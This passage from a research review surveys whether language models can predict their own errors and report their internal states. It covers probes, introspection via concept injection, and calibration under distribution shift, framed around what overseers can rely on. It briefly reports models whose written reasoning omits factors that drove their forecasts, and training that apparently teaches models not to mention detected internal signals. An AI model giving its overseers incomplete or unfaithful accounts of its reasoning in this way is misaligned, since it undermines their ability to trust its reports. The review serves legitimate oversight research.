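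A probe fitted to a model's activations can be much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's activations after it had finished reasoning and just before it answered. On one set of factual questions, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812. The probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913, even though they had fitted it to a different set of questions. The probe was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question, where its AUROC was 0.650.

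Xi and colleagues then trained a model to report some of this information. They replaced the confidence figures in the original model's responses with the probe's estimates and trained the base version of that model on the results. On kinds of questions not used in training, the ECE of the trained model's stated confidence was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. An overseer can read this stated confidence without access to the activations.

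A model's written reasoning can also leave out information that its activations contain. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the material given to a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning didn't change to match. Across cases, changes in the model's behaviour correlated at 0.22 with changes in its reasoning and at 0.57 with changes in a probe's output.

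A successful probe may be picking up something that anyone could see in the question, such as an obscure name, so its success doesn't prove that the model has privileged access. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that, after controlling for such features, the model's own contribution was much smaller than earlier work had reported.

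One way to measure that contribution is to add activations to a predictor that already uses everything visible from outside. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first combined the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations then raised AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but by only about 0.004 on a task where models had to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses. Activations could add little on the recall task because the code a model produced was already a very good clue to whether it was invented. Both models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

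Other researchers report a larger benefit from access to a model's internals. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a small network that takes as input a model's activations and attention patterns while the model answers. On mathematics problems answered by a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the network had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an outside judge. But on the mathematics answers of the largest model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Gemini scored 0.92 and the network 0.85. The network also had an advantage unrelated to access, because it had trained on thousands of graded answers from the model it was judging and Gemini had not.

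### How agreement between models hides private information

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) removed this imbalance by fitting the same kind of probe to different models. To predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, the researchers fitted one probe to Llama's activations and others to those of Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B as they processed the same question. All the probes were trained on whether Llama's answers were correct, and none received an answer as input. The researchers repeated this with each model as the target, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

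On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's activations predicted its own results slightly better on factual questions. But they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' results, which suggests that Gemma simply represents the questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Gemma's activations might contain a private signal about whether Gemma will succeed, and this would usually predict Llama's success too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model contains a perfect signal about its own result and nothing about the other's. For 100 questions with 80% agreement, the two signals might predict Llama's results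 as follows:

| What happens | Number of questions | Prediction from Gemma's signal | Prediction from Llama's signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models are right | 55 | Correct | Correct |
| Both models are wrong | 25 | Correct | Correct |
| Only Llama is right | 10 | Wrong | Correct |
| Only Gemma is right | 10 | Wrong | Correct |

Gemma's signal predicts 80 of Llama's results correctly without containing any information about Llama. Llama's own signal predicts 100 in this example, but real signals are far weaker. With weaker signals the gap is small, and an outside model that better represents how hard a question is can close it.

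The disagreement set consists of the 20 questions that only one model answers correctly. Gemma's signal about its own correctness doesn't help predict Llama's results on these questions, so if Llama's activations still predict those results better than Gemma's do, Llama's activations probably contain information that Gemma's lack. Ashuach and colleagues fitted their probes to all the questions and used the disagreement set only for testing. Llama is right on that set exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a probe fitted to Gemma's activations on those questions alone could have learned to predict Llama's successes by detecting Gemma's errors.

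On factual questions, each model's own activations now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, which is a share of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect 1:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The advantage is smaller when measured in AUROC itself. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the significant differences ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The largest, for Gemma on trivia questions, closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, both close to guessing. These figures are averages over the network's layers. Using the best layer for each probe raised the difference for Gemma to 0.081.

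A model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics, even in the disagreement set. Outside probes did better on most layers for school mathematics problems, although the disagreement sets contained only 142 to 216 of those problems.

The contrast between facts and mathematics may arise because any model that reads a mathematics problem can detect whether it has many steps, but a question about a footballer's birthplace doesn't show whether another model has retained the answer from its training text. The results by layer are consistent with this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network, where other research has found that models retrieve facts.

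The amount of private information is harder to estimate, because the disagreement set puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During fitting, the probe on Gemma's activations may have learned to rely on a signal of Gemma's own correctness, which was usually a good guide to Llama's results. In the disagreement set, that signal predicts the wrong result for Llama, which may explain part of the self-probe's lead. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone would have hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes got worse by more. But a misleading signal would also have hurt the outside probes more. The result is still evidence of private information, because Gemma's activations can only mislead the probe in this way if they contain something specific to Gemma.

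### How the two findings fit together

Xiao and colleagues' finding of almost no advantage for self-prediction is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' finding of a real one. Both found that, on an ordinary mix of questions, an outsider predicts a model's errors about as well as the model does. Ashuach and colleagues show that this can be true even if the model has some private information, because that information matters on only about a fifth of factual questions and is weak there. Such a small amount of private information would also be consistent with the slight lead for self-prediction in Xiao and colleagues' question-only figures.

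The first result is more useful to an overseer because nobody can pick out the disagreement set without already knowing which answers are right. An overseer can see when two models give different answers, and a private signal might then help choose between them, but at an AUROC of 0.53 it would do little better than chance.

An outside predictor can also be easier to reuse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a probe fitted to one model worked poorly on another, even within the same family. In the GPT-2 family, an AUROC of 0.68 fell to 0.59 when the probe was transferred in one direction and to chance in the other. Ghasemabadi and Niu had more success in the Qwen3 family. Their reader trained on the smallest model reached 0.93 on a larger model's mathematics answers, compared with 0.96 for a reader trained on the larger model itself. Xiao and colleagues' generalized predictor reads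 only text, so it can be applied to another company's new model even if that model's activations are secret.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Xiao and colleagues compared models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ashuach and colleagues mainly used models with 7 to 9 billion, plus one larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had a significant advantage in predicting its own errors on two of the three factual datasets but none on mathematics.

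Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested models closer to the frontier, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question, yes or no. When one model said yes and another said no, this difference barely helped predict which would do better. The relation averaged 0.037 for general knowledge, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

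Moran and Whiting also compared a model's confidence in itself, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average judgment of all the models. The group average predicted the model's results better in six of seven tests. In one of those six, its AUROC was 0.750, against 0.622 for the model's own confidence. But the models being predicted in the seven tests were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

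Some models' confidence did indicate which mathematics problems they could solve better than others, which at first made mathematics look like an exception. But models trained to reason were often solving the problem before saying whether they could, and Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. A model that does this can still give an overseer a useful warning, but any other model able to solve the problem could give the same one.

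Evidence is mixed on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their errors. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in all five model families it tested, a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models did.

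Moran and Whiting studied only what models report, so frontier models could contain private information that their yes-or-no answers don't express. None of these studies ran the disagreement test on the activations of frontier models. Outside researchers generally can't, because the companies don't share those activations. A company could run the test on two of its own models, but if similar training makes them succeed and fail on the same questions, there would be few disagreements to test.

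The strongest models' errors may also be harder for an outsider to predict. Part of the generalized predictor's success came from its ability to answer MMLU questions itself, and an 8-billion-parameter model has much less of the knowledge needed for problems that only the strongest models can solve. It could still learn which kinds of problem those models tend to get wrong from records of their graded answers, if someone can grade them.

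## Whether models can report on their own internal states

Training an outside predictor on a kind of question requires graded answers to such questions. Without them, the model itself might still give a useful warning, provided that the warning depends on what is happening inside it. Suppose someone asks a model when a small town opened its first library. The question looks as easy as thousands that the model has answered correctly, so a model that judges by apparent difficulty will state high confidence, and an outsider who reads the question will also expect a right answer. But if the model is inventing the date, its activations may differ from those it has when it recalls a fact. A confidence report that depended on this difference could warn of the error even if nobody had graded answers to similar questions.

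In most tests of introspection, researchers ask a model to predict what it will say, or they change its activations and ask what it notices. These tests don't involve right and wrong answers, but they matter here because a model whose reports never depend on its internal states can't give the warning about the library.

### Telling introspection from a good guess

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan have proposed a broad definition of introspection, which covers any accurate report of an internal state that the state helped to cause. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose instead that introspection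 must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal effort.

They applied the definition to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Four OpenAI and Google models wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. But the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so a model can learn about the setting only from the words already chosen. The experiment shows that models infer these reports from the text, but temperature may be a poor test of whether they can report anything else.

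### Predicting one's own behaviour

In an early experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of the reply it would give to a prompt. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. If the first model had no other information about itself, the two should have predicted equally well. In one comparison, the first model's predictions were correct 48.5% of the time and the second model's 31.8%. The method failed for predictions about longer outputs.

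Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model might predict the second character of its answer by simulating the answer and reading off that character. They treat predicting whether the answer is correct as a different task. Asked when a library opened, a model could correctly predict that it will answer "1923" without having any sign that the library opened in 1931.

Similarity between models offers another explanation. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so its general view of a subject may predict its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes this into account. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated how strongly each model favoured the first sentence:

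$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(\text{sentence}_1) - \log P(\text{sentence}_2)$$

They then asked the models which sentence was better English and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, which they call ΔMeta. If model A can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of another model B:

$$\text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_A) > \text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

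If a model can report on its own internal states, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, even if the two models differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. In one experiment, models' answers matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well as their own, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, which asked models which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

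These models were not trained in self-prediction, and the researchers did not repeat the 2024 experiment with nearly identical models, so similarity is only a possible explanation for the earlier gap.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which the models have to do without writing out any reasoning:

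- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own reply.
- Predict which option one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
- Identify which of five wordings of a question led to one of one's own replies.
- Write clues from which another copy of the same model can guess a secret word.

The best model predicted the right word 60.4% of the time. The best score on the five wordings was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. Nearly every model scored above 90% with the clues, so that task hardly distinguishes between them.

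On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But a model can beat the average of other models without beating a near-twin. Suppose a model and its near-twin each predict the model's behaviour correctly 60% of the time, and three unrelated models do so 45% of the time. The other four models then average about 49%, giving the model an apparent advantage of 11 points.

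The evidence from the dilemmas has a similar problem. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its own long-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its reasoned choice by analysing the dilemma a little more carefully, without using any information about itself.

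### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided these difficulties by changing something inside the model that nobody could see in the text. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models. His method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer just before it answers "Tell me about bread." Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread.
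2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials will include an injection. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, add the list to its activations h at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength α, so that they become $h + \alpha v$.
4. Have another model grade the reply. A successful reply makes sense, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, and it reports the thought before it mentions the concept.

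A model with "bread" added to its activations tends to write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own words, as anyone else could. It therefore matters whether the model reports the injection before or after it starts writing about bread.

Lindsey injected 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models in public use raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean was calm.

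An alarm with these figures would miss most problems. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers come from a disturbed state and that the model notices such states as often as Opus 4.1 noticed and named injected concepts. It would flag 20 and miss 80, so about 0.8% of the answers without a warning would still come from a disturbed state, down from 1% of all answers. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, the model would give about 300 false warnings along with the 20 correct ones.

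In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. In its next turn, the model typically called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as its own. Its report about whether the word was intended apparently depended on its earlier internal state. The injected concept made that report false, so a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about what happened.

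### Noticing without identifying

Lindsey's 20% figure combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in two very large open models, using 821 concepts. The Qwen model noticed an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for noticing and 12.9% for naming. The two models gave no false alarms in a combined 80 trials without an injection.

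When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should have resembled the injected concepts, but the researchers found no such relation. Putting the concept word into the conversation before asking the question helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, which suggests that naming and detection work differently.

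Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, which the stockings experiment illustrates. A person may notice that something has happened in their mind and then make up an explanation. Similarly, a model's statement that something is wrong may deserve more weight than its account of what is wrong.

Some of their other tests weaken the result. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when they asked whether a different model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the researchers still think there is a real effect at some layers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) treats yes-or-no tests of small models as unsound, because injections can push these models towards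 "yes" whatever the question.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B notices injected concepts. Some patterns of activity, which they call gates, push the model to answer "No" by default. Other patterns, called evidence carriers, respond to a wide range of injected concepts and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers.

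Models learn to notice injected thoughts during the training that follows next-token prediction. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Macar and colleagues suspected that later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model that reports nothing unusual may therefore contain a signal that training taught it not to mention.

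### Unusual states and unusual prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal states rather than merely reacting to them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would often be right, but it wouldn't represent its state as its own.

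An overseer could still use that program's warnings. The second condition matters for claims that a model is aware of itself, but privileged access matters more for deciding whether to rely on a report.

Singh and colleagues found that some earlier experiments failed the privileged-access condition. In one, researchers divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but a simple classifier did at least as well using only the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the network processes them. The model therefore may not have needed to read its own activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a direction in the activations unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

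A second experiment concerned prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers had asked models to predict labels for how strongly each competing belief was represented inside them. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. For one kind of label, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier detected how common the names were.

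Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition because it leaves the text unchanged. Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting, because in Lindsey's design only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often reported an injected thought in the added trials too. Even when given a third option, to say that the prompt had influenced them, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection.

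Their results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into them. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's test isn't enough to establish introspection, not that models are incapable of it. A model that reports an injected thought after being told it is obsessed with bread may be detecting a real effect on its internal state but misidentifying the cause.

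### Later tests

Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) answered this criticism in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just put the injected concept into words. In their test, the model sees ten labelled words and has to say which one the researchers altered internally, or answer "none", so a general tendency to say yes doesn't help. When a word was altered, three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. These figures are probably higher than for concepts in general, because the test used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials. Llama also named a position in 37% of trials with no alteration.

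Locating an alteration may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences, then compared the model's answer with that of a simple probe reading its activations. The probe identified the right sentence 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. On an untrained network, the probe still reached 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A strong alteration evidently leaves traces that spread through the network, and a model can learn to report them without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. When the researchers made the alteration a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

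In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that models trained to report their internal states can learn to predict those states from the text that normally determines them, which they call causal bypass. They trained small models to report individual internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron, and the reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports for many neurons, especially in later layers, didn't follow the new value.

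They largely fixed this by also training on replaced values. Their loss has three parts:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}$$

The first two parts penalise errors in reporting natural and replaced values, and w sets the balance between them. The third penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. After this training, the reports followed the replaced values and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

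Confidence training could produce the same bypass. If the questions that look difficult are also the ones a model gets wrong, the model can score well by reporting how difficult each question looks. It could learn to do something else only if training included questions whose apparent difficulty didn't match its internal state.

Models can also acquire a tendency before they can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine to pick for someone with fixed but unstated preferences about noise and price. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave each feature. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92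 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report.

They also compared the trained parts of each model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The two sets were more alike in models whose reports were accurate, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. An overseer with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to test whether a self-report has the same source as the behaviour it describes.

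Some states seem to go almost entirely unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state representing pain that changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could still read the state from the model's activations where its answer formed. Without training to name the state, the model reported pain more often than in matched comparison trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. Training could teach it to name the state without error. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

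### From noticing a change to knowing when one is right

The injection experiments don't measure whether a model knows when its answers are right. A model could notice every injected concept and still miss its own errors, because an error needn't involve anything unusual inside the model. If the training text gave the wrong date for the library, the model may recall that date just as it recalls correct ones. Introspection could at best reveal errors that leave some trace there, such as those that come from guessing.

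Experiments that alter a model's confidence test more directly whether it can report on its internal states. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence depends partly on an assessment it stores just after its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the same model's decisions to decline a question also depend on internal confidence signals, but not on privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

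*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the activity that predicts whether a model will commit to an answer is almost independent of the activity that represents correctness. When researchers pushed Gemma 4 towards low confidence, it declined to answer more often. A model could therefore report accurately how committed it is to an answer, yet be as committed to many of its wrong answers as to its right ones.

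A direct test would disrupt a model's recall of particular facts without changing the questions, so that someone who saw only the questions would expect the usual accuracy. If the model can report on its own internal states, its stated confidence should fall on the questions it now gets wrong. Its confidence should stay the same after equally large disruptions that leave its answers right, since otherwise the drop might only be a response to being disrupted.

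## What happens to accuracy and confidence when conditions change

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The model is right on 95% of the easy questions, which concern ordinary purchases, and on 50% of the hard ones, which concern orders from abroad. At first 90% of the questions are easy, so the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Then the shop starts advertising overseas, and half the questions are hard. Accuracy falls to 72.5%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

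An overseer who relied on the old track record would still expect 90.5% accuracy. But if the model assigns 95% confidence to its easy answers and 50% to its hard ones, it stays perfectly calibrated, because it is still right at those rates. Its average confidence falls from 90.5% to 72.5%, so the overseer can see the drop in accuracy before anyone grades a new answer.

The model doesn't need self-knowledge for this. A program that looked at the delivery address could sort the questions just as well. An overseer who knew about the new customers could also reweight the old graded sample, as a clinic that mostly treats children can.

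Suppose the mix stays at 90 to 10, but the shop changes its refund rules for ordinary purchases and nobody updates the model. It keeps giving the old rules, which are now right for only 70% of the easy questions, and still reports 95% confidence in those answers. Its accuracy falls to 68%, but the old track record and the average confidence both stay at 90.5%. The questions look the same as before, and the model recalls the old rules just as it did when they were correct, but someone who had read the new rules would spot the problem at once.

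Both changes fit one formula. If group g makes up a share w_g of the questions and the model is right on a share a_g of that group, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

The advertising changed the shares w, and the new rules changed an accuracy a. Confidence figures adjust to a change in w automatically, because each answer has its own figure. They adjust to a change in a only if something makes the model less confident. (The guarantee of conformal prediction lapses in both cases, since old and new cases are no longer exchangeable.)

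Many real changes fall between these two, and they provide the best argument for self-knowledge. A model might start guessing on a kind of question that nobody has graded, as in the example of the invented library date, and confidence that depended on its internal state would drop immediately. If this is right, a model's own confidence should hold up better on unfamiliar tasks than predictors fitted from outside.

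### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Ovadia and colleagues warned in 2019, before today's chatbots, that confidence estimates can be reliable on the kind of data used in training and unreliable on other kinds. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested whether better training can overcome this. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model states one confidence before it starts to reason and another after it has answered. Before reasoning, it can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one. Afterwards, it can assess the answer it actually gave. Leaving out a point for correct formatting, the reward is

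$$c + \left[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\right]$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that are right.

The researchers then tested the second confidence figure on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (1,000 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions).

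| Test | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On the unfamiliar sets, both models were far better calibrated than versions trained only to give correct answers, whose calibration errors ranged from 0.317 to 0.942.

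The smaller model partly adjusted to the change in questions on SimpleQA. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence was between 75% and 81% on mathematics and at most 35% on SimpleQA. Something about the new questions evidently lowered its confidence. But it answered only 5% of them correctly, so an overseer who took its confidence figures literally would have expected several times as many right answers as there were.

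On GPQA, the smaller model looked well calibrated after the calibration training, but its AUROC had barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The training had lowered its confidence to about the right level without making it any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The larger model did get better at this, and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731. Small differences in AUROC between tests mean little, because AUROC depends on the mix of questions. In the shop example, it rises from 0.74 to 0.78 when the overseas customers arrive, though the model hasn't changed.

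One comparison method, a simplified version of CoCA, behaved much like the flat model that gives every answer the same confidence. With the larger model, it had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508, which suggests that it gave nearly every problem a confidence close to the model's accuracy of 83%. If it had also given every answer 83% confidence on the other benchmarks, its calibration errors would have been about 0.21 on GPQA, 0.21 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on SimpleQA. The measured errors were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76.

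### A model's own confidence against fitted predictors

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the full version of CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before it answers and training rewards the confidence and the answer separately. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics, programming and factual questions.

They compared CoCA with two predictors fitted to graded mathematics answers from models trained only for accuracy. One was a probe on the answering model's activations, and the other was an outside assessor, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw only the question. The table gives the AUROC of each.

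| Size of answering model | Subject | Outside assessor | Probe | CoCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Programming | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 1.5B | Facts | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 3B | Programming | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 3B | Facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7B | Programming | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
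| 7B | Facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

For the two larger models, the assessor and the probe predicted errors well in mathematics but lost most of that ability in the other subjects. CoCA had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons outside mathematics, but with the 3-billion-parameter model its AUROC also dropped, from 0.88 in mathematics to 0.67 in programming.

CoCA's advantage in calibration was less consistent. It had the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons, but for the largest model on factual questions its ECE was 0.26, the same as the assessor's and worse than the probe's 0.21. That model got 77% of the programming problems right, but the probe's ECE on them was 0.71, so the probe apparently rated most of the correct code as wrong.

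A later experiment had a similar result. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics to state their confidence in both their reasoning and their answer, and penalised them for trusting reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They then tested the models on six other sets of questions, three requiring complex reasoning and three about facts. Qwen3-8B's average AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.69, while that of an outside estimator trained on graded mathematics answers fell from 0.83 to 0.57.

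Before this training, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 on the same six sets. So the outside estimator did worse on unfamiliar questions than asking the model before training, and RL-ARC did only slightly better than that. After training, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones on these sets, with an AUROC of 0.54, though its ECE was slightly better than on mathematics (0.16 compared with 0.18).

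These results fit the argument for self-knowledge, but they don't show that a model's access to itself caused them. The probe that CoCA was compared with also had access to the model's internal state, yet it did badly outside mathematics. Access is evidently not enough if the predictor has learned to rely on signals that only work for one subject.

CoCA and the outside assessor differ in more than access. CoCA's target changes during training as the model's accuracy changes, while the assessor learns from a fixed set of grades. Size could also matter, although for the smallest answering model the assessor started as a copy of that model and still did worse. A fairer test would train an outside model of the same size, by the same method, to predict another model's errors. The generalized predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on the answers of eight models suggests that outside models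 can learn broader patterns, though its calibration also got worse on a new kind of question.

An overseer can't tell from familiar questions which training will carry over to unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues made a version of their 7-billion-parameter model with the targets for the two confidence figures swapped. It was slightly better calibrated than the original on mathematics (an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296).

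Li and colleagues found something similar when they stopped rewarding CoCA's confidence and answers separately and applied both rewards to the whole response. AUROC barely changed on mathematics, from 0.73 to 0.74, but fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on programming. Testing only on mathematics would not have revealed the advantage of separate rewards.

### Using agreement when nobody has graded the answers

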